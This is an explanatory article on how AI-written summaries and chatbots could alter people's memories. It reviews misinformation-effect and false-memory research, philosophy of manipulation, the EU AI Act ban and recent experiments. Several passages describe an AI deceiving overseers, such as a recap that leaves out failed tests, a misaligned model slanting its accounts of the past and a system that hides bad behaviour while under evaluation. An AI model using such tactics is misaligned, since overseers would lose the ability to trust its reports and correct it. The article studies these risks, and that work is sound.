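# How a deceptive AI system could exploit known weaknesses in human memory

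## How influence through memory differs from persuasion by argument

Influence through memory is a change in belief that comes from what a person later remembers or finds familiar, rather than from an argument they accepted when they heard it. Psychologists have studied the memory effects involved for about half a century, mostly in eyewitnesses and in people who read or hear the same claim several times. These effects matter for AI safety because people now ask AI systems to summarise meetings, recap earlier conversations and report on the systems' own work. People who rely on these accounts will later mistake part of what the system told them for their own memory. A malicious AI system, or a malicious person who controls one, might exploit this to change the beliefs of the public or of overseers, the people who check, approve or evaluate an AI system's work.

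### How memory works

Psychologists divide memory into three stages. Encoding turns only part of an experience into a lasting trace. A witness who watches a robber's hands, for example, encodes little about the face. Storage keeps the trace over time, though it weakens or mixes with later information. Retrieval brings the trace back when a cue prompts it.

Remembering an event is closer to rebuilding it than to replaying it. In *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the sense of time, Pendleton and Clayton (2026) describe a system that stores details and recombines them. Someone who imagines a future birthday party starts with general knowledge (cake, guests, presents) and adds details from parties they attended. Remembering a past party uses largely the same process. In their account, the system evolved to anticipate what comes next, and being good at recombining details flexibly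 makes it worse at reproducing them exactly. Schacter, Guerin and St Jacques likewise treat several kinds of memory error, including those that follow false information about an event, as by-products of useful processes such as updating a memory with new information. If they are right, these errors are part of normal memory, and being careful is not enough to eliminate them.

False memories are common and can form even when nobody sets out to deceive, as happened with the clock at Bologna's main railway station. A bomb damaged the clock in 1980, but workers soon repaired it and it ran until 1996. When it then stopped for good, the city set its hands to the time of the explosion as a memorial. Researchers later asked people who knew the clock about it, and 92% remembered it as stopped ever since the bombing.

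People also retrieve different kinds of memory. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which holds personal episodes, from semantic memory, which holds facts detached from any episode. Pendleton and Clayton give the example that a person can know Paris is the capital of France without remembering the lesson in which they learned it. Remembering the lesson would mean re-experiencing the classroom and the teacher's voice. Source memory is the part of episodic memory that preserves where a piece of knowledge came from, and source monitoring is the process of judging where a memory came from.

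A claim can also feel familiar when a person can't remember where they encountered it. The feeling is much the same whether the claim came from a textbook or from an advertisement the person laughed at.

In the misinformation effect, false information encountered after an event makes a person's memory of it less accurate. For example, a witness who reads a report containing a wrong detail may later remember seeing that detail.

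The truth effect, also called the illusory truth effect, is the tendency to find a claim more believable after it has been repeated. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to read or understand, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign that the statement is true.

Source amnesia means remembering a claim but forgetting where one learned it. A person may remember a rumour for years after forgetting who started it, the one fact that would have discredited it.

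### A definition and a test

Suppose a reviewer reads in an AI system's notes that a colleague approved a certain change in March. Asked that afternoon, the reviewer would say that the notes mention an approval but that they haven't checked it. In June, although no one has offered an argument in the meantime, the reviewer remembers the approval as something they knew about at the time.

A message influences someone through memory if they accepted no argument for its claim when they encountered it, but later believe the claim more than they would have without the message, because they recall something in its favour or because it feels familiar. A typical sign is that the change in belief persists, or even grows, after the person has forgotten the message or its source.

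That sign alone is not enough, because people also keep well-founded beliefs after forgetting the grounds for them. Few adults could reproduce the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, though most once accepted some version of it. The two kinds of influence differ when a person first encounters the message, so the test requires measurements soon afterward and again later, and a comparison with people who never saw the message.

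"Argument" here includes taking someone's word for something. If the reviewer believed the notes in March because such notes are normally right, they accepted testimony, which is a modest reason for belief. But by June, "the notes say so" has turned into "I knew that" in the reviewer's memory. A reviewer who learns that the notes are unreliable will doubt what they remember reading in them, but has no reason to doubt what they take for their own knowledge. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher whose experiments on AI and false memory are discussed later, made a similar point to Flam in *AI doesn't just lie — it can make you believe it*. He said that a deceiver need not forge a newspaper's website, only convince people that they once read something there. "People don't usually question their own memory," he said.

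Lying is the closest comparison to influence through memory. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, report broad agreement that deception involves an intention to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. A lie in the ordinary sense also requires a false statement, and it succeeds when the listener believes it. Influence through memory can work through true statements, and through statements the listener did not believe when they heard them. The two overlap when someone rejects a lie but finds it familiar months later.

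Someone persuaded by an argument can ask for the evidence, find the gap in it and change their mind back. Someone put under emotional pressure can feel it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives the example of Irving, who tries to get Tonya to do something by nagging her, making her feel guilty or letting her know he will sulk. Tonya knows what Irving is doing, and she may give in and resent it. A person whose memory has shifted doesn't notice the change, so they have no reason to examine it or resent it.

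### Would philosophers call it manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most theories into three families, which have different implications for influence through memory.

Theories in the first family hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend an influential version in which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Alan Strudler's variant is even closer to the memory cases, since it describes a chain of events that has its effect only because the person is unaware of the chain. Someone who realised that a claim seemed true only because they were encountering it for the fifth time would have good reason to discount the feeling. The standard objection to these theories is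 that nagging and guilt trips are done openly, yet most people call them manipulative. This shows that manipulation need not be hidden, but it doesn't count against applying the theories to the memory cases, where the influence is hidden. A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is harder to defend here because it would condemn graphic warnings about smoking and, by the same logic, every public health slogan that works by repetition.

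On the trickery view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a state of mind is faulty if a belief is false, attention goes to something irrelevant, or an emotion doesn't suit the situation. The model case is Iago, who fills Othello with false suspicion. Planting a false memory fits this view easily. Repeating a true claim fits less well, because the listener ends up with a true belief, and a defender of the view would have to locate the fault in excessive confidence or misdirected attention. Some versions also define "faulty" by what the manipulator thinks is faulty, which is hard to apply to software that may hold no view on the matter. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account and rejects it, but still credits it with explaining many standard cases.

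The pressure view does not cover influence through memory. Its classic example, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, is a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Memory effects attach no such unwelcome consequence to refusing. Most defenders of the view claim only that some manipulation is pressure, so the memory cases do not refute them. Joel Rudinow's mixed definition of 1978 says that one manipulates by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Read literally, it covers the memory cases, although Rudinow meant the second half to describe tactics of pressure.

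Nearly all these theories assume the manipulator has intentions. Carroll and colleagues wanted concepts that would apply to an AI system whose designers did not intend it to manipulate anyone, and they proposed four axes along which definitions of manipulation can vary: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training. The paper defines this precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that link a system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the quantity the system learns to maximise (its utility). The system has an incentive to control a variable *X* if a path runs from its actions to its utility through *X*. If *X* is what a human rater remembers about the system's earlier work, such a path exists whenever the rater scores that work from memory. An incentive does not guarantee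 the behaviour, and the time span of training also matters. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system optimised over many steps has more room for manipulation than one optimised over a single step. For example, a model scored at the end of each reply gets no reward for a belief that takes a month to form.

For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has an inner life. This criterion is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether they were influenced may mislead, because people misjudge how systems work and tend to say yes. The problem is worse with memory, because people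 would have to rely on the altered memory to notice the change. Judging harm requires someone to decide what the person would have believed otherwise and whether the difference is bad, and both questions quickly become political.

Influence through memory is therefore highly covert in most cases, while its harm depends on the claim, and incentive and intent depend on the system behind it. Later work relies heavily on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user, and measures it by the shift in belief during a conversation. That measure would miss a belief that changes only weeks later. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

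### The European prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that uses subliminal techniques, which act below or beyond conscious awareness, or "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive ones. The ban applies where the technique has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" the behaviour of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". This must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on sexual imagery to Article 5 and left point (a) unchanged.

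Whether the AI Act's prohibition covers influence through memory depends on whether the technique counts as subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, illustrate subliminal techniques mainly with stimuli too brief or too faint to notice. People can notice a repeated claim, although they don't notice its effect on their beliefs. "Purposefully manipulative" fits better, because the Commission explains that such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases. No human needs to have intended the manipulation, and the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues for the point that a system may learn manipulative behaviour from its training data. Deceptive techniques include presenting false or misleading information, and the Commission notes, drawing on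 consumer law, that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation.

The later conditions are harder to meet. The Commission counts interference with "opinion- and belief-formation" as part of the distortion, but the distorted belief must feed into a decision that threatens significant harm. Making the public slightly surer of a false claim is not covered if nobody acts on it, but giving an overseer a false memory that leads them to approve a dangerous system could be. In its guidelines, the Commission gives the related example of a system that suspends its bad behaviour while under evaluation, which the Act may prohibit where significant harm is likely. The Commission also says that authorities should read the prohibitions narrowly. A year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* identified no announced enforcement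 action, so it is not yet known how a regulator would argue such a case.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a patient asks an app to remind them every morning that a certain medicine does not mix with grapefruit. The warning is true, and the patient accepted it when the doctor explained it. Daily repetition may still make them surer than the explanation did, and that extra confidence comes from influence through memory. It would be odd to call this manipulation, because the patient asked for the reminders, knows where they come from and can switch them off. Carroll and colleagues also accept that a person can meaningfully consent to influence. The definition therefore covers how someone is influenced, whether or not the influence is wrong. The case would be different if the app repeated a contested claim that the patient had never asked about.

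In the second case, an AI system gives a manager a recap of a week of work in which every sentence is true, but it leaves out two failed tests. Carroll and colleagues give an example of the same technique, in which someone keeps a person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. If the manager reads the recap and immediately concludes that the week went well, they have drawn a reasonable inference from misleading evidence, and memory plays little part. But if the manager saw the failed tests on Tuesday and a month later remembers the week as the recap described it, the recap has displaced a memory. The same text can have both effects, on different readers or on the same reader at different times, and checking its sentences for falsehoods would reveal neither.

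The last case is a wrong summary that nobody intended. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that the usual picture, in which a chatbot "hallucinates at" a user by producing something false, leaves out what happens when people use chatbots to remember. Osler starts from Otto, a character the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers invented in 1998. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes in a notebook what other people would remember, and Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook is literally part of his memory.

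Osler's "LLM-Otto" relies on a chatbot that stores his past conversations. When he asks it for his favourite places in New York, it includes among the real ones a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist. If it also shows him a generated photograph of himself there, he may come to remember visiting. Otto experiences this as remembering, rather than as receiving a report from a stranger. Osler says that Otto hallucinates *with* the AI, meaning that the error belongs to the joint process of man and machine. The more accessible, personalised and trusted a tool is, the more it becomes part of someone's memory.

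Otto treats the chatbot's output as recollection and does not assess it as a claim, whether or not the chatbot is part of his mind. By the test above, that is influence through memory, and it can happen without a deceiver. Osler's argument is conceptual, though, and the LLM-Otto thought experiment cannot show how often real users form such memories or how long they last.

Osler's main real example is closer to bad testimony and emotional encouragement than to a change in memory. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had spent weeks telling a companion chatbot that he was an assassin. The chatbot praised his plan, which he took as support at the time, but the delusion was his own, and clinicians judged that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler's passing remark about couples fits the definition better. Two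 partners who share a false memory can confirm it to each other until both are surer than either would have been alone.

### Where the influence could come from

Otto can end up with the same false memory for different reasons. In the museum case, the cause is error. The philosopher Robert Clowes, from whom Osler adapted the example, described another cause, in which the company behind Otto's app quietly replaces his personal list with a generic top ten, so what he "remembers" liking now depends on commercial policy. That is misuse by an operator, and a government or a fraudster could do the same for worse ends. The remaining possibility is that the AI model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and that it slants its accounts of the past to serve those aims.

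Carroll and colleagues similarly distinguish between people who use AI to manipulate, systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, and incidental behaviour. The law also treats these cases differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, a system that incidentally produces false information may escape the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

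Otto's memory will not show which of these happened. An experiment on human subjects can establish that a wrong summary changes what people recall, but it can't establish whether the error came from a bug, an instruction or a hidden aim. Evidence of the origin has to come from the system's training, its instructions, and the pattern of its errors over many users. Errors that lean in one direction rather than scatter may suggest a purpose, but they don't prove one, because a model trained on human approval can lean steadily towards whatever pleases its user without anyone having planned it.

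## The misinformation effect: how later information changes memory of an event

In 1974 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and a student, John Palmer, showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the words "smashed into" instead of "hit". Speed is hard to judge, so the wording might have changed only their guesses and not their memories. To test this, Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment in which they asked viewers a week later whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 14% of the "hit" group.

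According to *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), hundreds of later experiments follow the same three steps. People witness an event, usually on film or in slides. Some of them then receive an account of the event that contains a false detail, while a control group receives an account without that detail. Finally, everyone takes a test on the original event, and the difference in accuracy between the groups measures the misinformation effect.

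*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies of the effect with 59,079 participants. On average, misinformation lowered accuracy by 0.735 standard deviations, which means a typical misled participant was less accurate than roughly three-quarters of those who were not misled. The results vary so much between studies that the review suggests treating the effect as a group of related phenomena.

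### Stop signs and yield signs

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) reports a pilot study and five experiments with 1,242 participants. Most of them watched 30 slides in which a red Datsun drives up to an intersection, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the intersection and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign. For some people, this question named the wrong sign. They had little reason to check that detail, because the question assumed the sign was there and asked about the other car.

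In the first experiment, 195 students spent 20 minutes on an unrelated story, then looked at pairs of slides and picked the one in each pair that they had seen before. When the question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% when it had named the wrong one. Guessing would have averaged 50%.

Some of the misled students might have remembered the stop sign but picked the yield sign because they thought the experimenters wanted it. Loftus, Miller and Burns tested this with 90 new participants, a third of whom read a question that mentioned no sign. In that neutral group, 19 of 30 chose correctly, compared with 13 of 30 in the misled group. Afterwards the researchers explained the purpose of the study and asked everyone to state separately which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Only 2 of the 17 misled participants who had chosen wrongly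 then said that they had seen one sign and read about another.

In the largest experiment, 648 students took the final test immediately or after 20 minutes, a day, two days or a week. They answered the questionnaire either right after the slides or just before the test. Excluding the immediate tests, 46% of misled students were correct if they had read the false detail right after the slides, compared with 31.5% if they had read it just before the test. Students who read nothing about a sign were only guessing within two days. Loftus, Miller and Burns concluded that a weaker memory is probably easier to alter. Their design can't quite show this, because students would also remember a late questionnaire better at the test. Separating these two explanations would have taken nearly three times as many students.

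The students also rated how sure they were. They were usually more confident when they were right, but among those who read the false detail late, wrong answers came with more confidence than correct ones. An investigator who trusted the most confident witnesses in that group would have done worse than one who ignored confidence.

Memory of traffic signs was easier to distort than memory of other objects. In the last experiment, 80 people saw a different accident and then read a description of it, supposedly written by someone who had studied the slides for much longer. When the description replaced one object with another, such as a shovel instead of skis leaning against a tree, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.3%. The researchers suggest that readers who imagine a shovel may not recognise the particular one on the test slide, whereas stop signs all look alike.

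### What happens to the original memory

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for what happens to the memory of the stop sign. The yield sign may overwrite it. Both signs may remain in memory, with the newer one blocking the older or coming to mind more easily. Or people may correctly remember encountering the yield sign but mistakenly think they saw it in the slides rather than read about it in the questionnaire, which is a source-monitoring error.

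Loftus, Miller and Burns leaned towards the view that later information changes the stored memory, but admitted that their data could not settle the question. Nobody can prove that a lost memory will never come back, because someone can always argue that the right cue hasn't been tried yet.

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* that the standard test could show a large misinformation effect even if no memory had changed.

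Suppose 100 people see a man pick up a hammer. By the time of the test, 40 remember the hammer and 60 have forgotten it or never noticed it. Asked to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver, the 40 answer correctly and half of the other 60 guess correctly, so 70 are right. Now suppose that before the test everyone reads an account that mentions a screwdriver, and 30 of the 60 who don't remember the tool adopt that detail and choose the screwdriver. The remaining 30 guess, and 15 of them are right. Accuracy drops from 70% to 55%, although everyone who remembered the hammer still does.

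McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test. They left out the false detail and asked people to choose between the original hammer and a new item, a wrench. People who believe the tool was a screwdriver find neither option familiar and have to guess, as they would have done without the false account. Misled people should therefore do as well as controls unless the false account has overwritten some memories, in which case they should do worse. The table shows both possibilities for the same 100 people. Its last row assumes that the screwdriver replaces the hammer in 20 of the 40 good memories.

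| | Correct, hammer or screwdriver | Correct, hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| No false account | 70 | 70 |
| False account, no memory damaged | 55 | 70 |
| False account, 20 memories overwritten | 35 | 60 |

Over six experiments, misled people averaged 72% on the modified test and controls averaged 75%, which is close to the middle row. The stop-sign results can be read the same way. If 8 of the 30 people in each group of the second 1978 experiment remembered the sign, and the other 22 in the neutral group guessed, that group would score 19. If 12 of the other 22 in the misled group adopted the false sign and 10 guessed, that group would score 13. Both scores match the actual results.

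Loftus, Jonathan Schooler and Willem Wagenaar replied the same year in *Fate of memory* (1985). They accepted that a wrong choice on the standard test could come from an altered memory, from the suggested detail filling a gap in memory or from a wish to please, and pointed out that the 1978 paper had already discussed these possibilities. Other researchers looked for damage to memory that the modified test might miss. In one experiment, misled people were as accurate on that test as controls but took longer to answer, whether they chose correctly or not. The false detail evidently interfered with some part of the process of answering, even when it did not change the answer.

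In the most recent attempt, *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), including Loftus, repeated the 1978 timing experiment online with a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto. In a later session, participants read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, and those who read about the wrong sign again did worse than controls. The researchers then gave people four options and let them bet points on their answers, so they could lose points by going along with the false statement. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so a wish to please explains part of it. When the researchers showed the misleading version first and the original event second, the effect disappeared on the two-option test. If people chose the false detail merely because it was more active in memory, some of the effect should have remained in either order. Wiechert and colleagues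 therefore favour the explanation that the false detail overwrites or blocks the original memory, but they caution that the order itself may have produced the result.

Most of this matters little for judging whether an AI system could mislead people through their memory, because the harm comes from what people report and act on. A reviewer who never noticed how many tests failed, and fills the gap from a wrong recap, will approve the same release as a reviewer whose correct memory was overwritten. McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument implies that people who paid little attention the first time are most exposed, because they have a gap to fill.

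Two parts of the dispute do matter in practice. Someone who goes along with a false detail to please an experimenter might not act on it when something is at stake, so experiments with bets are better evidence of danger than those without. And if the original memory survives, a reminder might bring it back, which would make the damage easier to repair.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

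Many of the known influences fit a principle called discrepancy detection. A person's recollection is more likely to change if they don't notice, when they encounter a false detail, that it conflicts with what they remember. Conflicts become harder to notice over time because the original memory fades. Loftus and colleagues report in their review that people accept misinformation more readily after a long delay, or if they were drunk or short of sleep during the event.

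The evidence on delay is mixed. A 1977 experiment by Dooling and Christiaansen found that false information distorted memory more when it came early. Their material was about a famous person whom participants already knew well, rather than a minor detail in a slide, but neither they nor Loftus, Miller and Burns could explain why that should reverse the result. The review of 480 studies also found that the misinformation effect is larger where control groups are more accurate. This is not very surprising, because misinformation can't lower accuracy much when the control group is already guessing.

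Some people who notice the conflict decide that their own memory must be wrong and adopt the new version. A recent study also contradicts the view, held by textbooks for decades, that people at least reject a blatant contradiction. That view came from a 1979 experiment in which Loftus found that participants resisted an obviously false claim and afterwards became more resistant to subtler ones as well. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated the experiment in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. They found neither kind of resistance, as Loftus (2025) acknowledged in a commentary, *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?* It would be unwise to assume that overseers will catch a false account just because the falsehood is large.

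Repetition strengthens the effect. In a 1996 experiment, Mitchell and Zaragoza showed people a burglary and a police chase, then asked them questions that introduced false details either once or three times. People accepted repeated details more often, especially when the details appeared in more than one form.

Whether people adopt false details also depends on who they think supplied them. In 1980 Dodd and Bradshaw showed participants slides of a car accident and then gave them a misleading account of it. Participants who were told the account came from a lawyer for one of the drivers rejected the false details, while those given no source adopted them. People discount an account when they can see whose interests it serves. They would have no such reason to distrust a meeting summary from an AI tool they regard as neutral.

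Other witnesses are an especially persuasive source. In 2003 Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people the same event on film, each from a different angle, with some details visible to only one of them. Both believed they had seen the same film. After the pairs discussed the event, 71% of participants reported at least one detail that only their partner could have seen, an effect psychologists call memory conformity. But pairs who recall an event together sometimes show a smaller misinformation effect than individuals, because one partner can reject a false detail that the other would have accepted. This protection depends on the partners having independent memories, so two colleagues who have both read the same wrong recap will tend to confirm each other's mistake.

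Some people are more susceptible to misinformation than others, but these differences offer limited protection. Young children and older adults are more susceptible on average, and people who score higher on intelligence tests are somewhat less so. But people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their own past in exceptional detail, accepted misinformation as often as other people. Training didn't protect military personnel either. After a harsh half-hour interrogation in an exercise, they could be misled about who had interrogated them. Resistance on one memory task may not carry over to another, so an organisation could not simply test its reviewers and pick the resistant ones.

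### From details to whole events

In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to create a memory of an entire event, rather than change a detail, such as a road sign, in the memory of a real one. They gave each of 24 people four short stories from their childhood and said an older relative had supplied them all. Three were true, but they had invented the fourth, in which the person had been lost in a shopping mall and rescued by an elderly stranger. After a written survey and two interviews, six of the 24 remembered all or part of the invented story.

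Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people, after excluding 63 others whose relatives thought they might really have been lost. In the written survey, 15% of participants described some memory of the false event, rising to 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second, after interviewers had encouraged people to keep thinking about it. Only 8% remembered substantially the whole event. The other 27% had partial memories, which could be as little as a vague impression of a kind old lady.

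Participants described their own memories differently. Just before they learned the truth, 14% said they remembered being lost, while a further 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. They rated the false memories as less clear than true ones (3.2 out of 10, against 6.1) and were less willing to testify to them in court. When the researchers revealed that one story was fake, 85% correctly identified it, although some may have done so by elimination, because families had often talked about the true events.

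Outsiders were easier to convince. The researchers showed interview extracts to 1,006 mock jurors without warning them that some of the events were invented. Jurors judged that the event had happened 70% of the time when the speaker claimed to remember being lost, and 58% of the time even when the speaker neither remembered it nor believed in it.

The measured rate of false memories depends heavily on what counts as a memory. In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) applied one coding system to reports from eight experiments and classified 30.4% as false memories. In another 23%, participants accepted the false event to some degree but did not remember it. The false memory rate was 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details, participants had to imagine the event, and there was no photograph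 of it. Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter had reported in 2015 that 70% of participants in their study formed false memories of committing a crime in their teens. When other researchers recoded the data with stricter criteria, they classified 26% as having a false memory and 43% as having a false belief.

Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin think that even the lower figures are too high. In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024) they reread the Irish transcripts that researchers had classed as false memories and checked them for six core details of the invented story. On average, people recalled fewer than two. A fifth of those with supposedly full memories and 58% of those with partial ones did not recall being lost at all. Half described something that might have happened to them on another occasion. Royal Holloway's announcement of the findings, *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false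 memory*, states as fact that these participants had been lost before.

Andrews and Brewin estimate that only 4% of the Irish participants formed a false memory. Kimberley Wade and colleagues reject that figure in their reply, *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). They argue that memory is reconstructive, so we should expect false memories to be made partly from real fragments, and that someone who moves a real episode to a different shop and year now remembers an event that never took place. Andrews and Brewin are convincing on the narrower point that few participants remembered a detailed scene. *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind* (2025) asks whether researchers' ratings of such interviews can be applied to real disputes at all.

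The 52% who came to believe in the event without remembering it may be the most important result for the question of influence. Murphy and colleagues expect people to act on what they think happened, and cite experiments in which merely believing in a bad childhood experience with a food changed what people intended to eat. But the procedure took weeks of attention from a trained interviewer and relied on a parent's authority, and few messages from an AI system would have either.

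Henry Otgaar and colleagues (2022) used a quicker method that doesn't involve a relative. They asked people which events on a list they had experienced. Later, they gave those who had never lost their swimming trunks a list that included this event among the ones they had supposedly confirmed. Depending on the measure, between 9% and 30% then falsely remembered losing them. A chatbot that misreports a previous conversation would likewise give the user a false record of their own earlier statements. The next section describes later experiments of this kind that tested AI systems directly.

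### Invented news before a referendum

People can also remember public events that never happened. In the week before Ireland's abortion referendum in May 2018, Gillian Murphy, Loftus and colleagues showed 3,140 people six news stories about the campaign and asked what they remembered of each. The researchers had made up two of the stories, which described scandals in the rival campaigns. *False Memories for Fake News During Ireland's Abortion Referendum* (2019) reports that almost half the participants remembered at least one of the invented events, and more than a third had a specific memory of it. A later warning that some stories might be false reduced these memories only slightly.

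This study used a single reading and no interviewer, so it is a closer model of mass influence than the shopping mall study, but it is weaker evidence about memory. People can easily say they remember a plausible news item when they don't, and real campaign stories may have resembled the invented ones. Participants also answered in the same session, so the study can't show whether the memories lasted until polling day.

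Supporters and opponents of legal abortion were both more likely to remember the invented scandal about the other side's campaign. The false memories therefore formed most easily in people who already disliked the accused side, and whose votes the story was least likely to change.

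## Experiments in which AI output changed what people remembered

Since 2024, several research teams have run the misinformation experiment with an AI system in place of the questionnaire or the fellow witness. Participants received the false details through an AI-written summary, a conversation with a chatbot or an AI-altered picture. False AI output made memory less accurate in almost all of these comparisons. Only a few of the experiments can show whether AI impaired memory more than a person or a printed form would have.

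### Summaries of an accident

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, first checked how often AI summaries contain errors. They used two 25-second animations in which a red car drives up to an intersection, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who then gets up and meets the driver. The animations differ only in the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other, as in the 1978 slides. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small and cheap models, each summarised both animations five times. The researchers prompted both models to write at least 300 words of neutral fact, without speculation.

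Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian-language account of the study, reports that every summary contained at least seven mistakes and one contained 21. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the 19 details the researchers had listed in advance as central. 65% of the summaries got something central wrong, and 60% added things that were not in the animation, such as extra cars or pedestrians. In one summary, the pedestrian never entered the road.

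Twenty summaries of two nearly identical animations can't establish an error rate, as SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out, and newer or larger models may do better. The result is also weak evidence about summaries of written material, such as meeting transcripts, which may be easier to summarize than video. But the collision is the only important event in the animation, so a reader who relied on these summaries would not know there had been an accident.

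The researchers then tested how a wrong summary affects the memory of people who saw the event themselves. They recruited American adults online; 360 started, 331 finished, and 328 remained after attention checks. Each participant watched one of the animations. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and then answered 12 two-choice questions about the animation. One question asked which sign the car had approached. Among people whose summary named the right sign, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one.

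The misled participants still remembered the animation in general. Participants answered the other 11 questions correctly 91.4% of the time on average, and 96.6% remembered that the accident happened in daylight, which the summary did not mention. But the misled group was no more accurate about the sign than if they had guessed. Some of them must have remembered the real sign, so if the rest had only guessed, accuracy would have been above 50%. Others must therefore have taken the false sign from the summary.

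Sim and her colleagues introduced the wrong sign themselves, by editing one of the better ChatGPT summaries into two versions that differed only in which sign they named. This makes the comparison clean, but the experiment can't show how often the models' own mistakes distort memory. SmarterArticles replies that the first part of the study shows such errors to be routine. That is partly right, because most of the summaries did get some central detail wrong. However, the most common fault was omission, and nobody in the memory experiment read a summary that left out the crash. An omission may not affect memory in the same way as a false detail, so the experiment doesn't show what a manager would remember after reading a weekly recap that omits two failed tests.

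The gap of 38.8 percentage points also overstates the harm, because an accurate summary reminds people of the right sign and so probably raised the comparison group's score. No group read a summary that left out the sign, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the accurate summary helping and how much from the wrong one misleading. The first of the 1978 experiments also compared right with wrong information, and the gap was 34 points after 20 minutes. The delays and materials differ, but an AI-written summary seems to mislead people about as well as a loaded question on paper did in 1978.

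Sim and her colleagues also told some participants that an AI system had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. After a misleading summary, 46.3% of those who thought AI had written it answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that knowing about the AI gave people "zero cognitive defense", which is too strong. If the groups were about equal in size, each had some 82 people, and the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points either way. Labeling a summary as AI-written could therefore still help noticeably, or even do slight harm, but the experiment rules out the possibility that it protects most readers.

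Another team studied the problem with a police report instead of a video summary. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, began testing how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference abstract by the same team, reports that errors in such a report can distort how people remember and view the incident. Participants had only read about the original event, so they had to keep two written accounts apart.

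### A chatbot that asks questions

Unlike a summary, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot can respond to what a witness says. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this affects false memories. Two hundred people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a supermarket. They thought the study was about how people react to footage of a crime.

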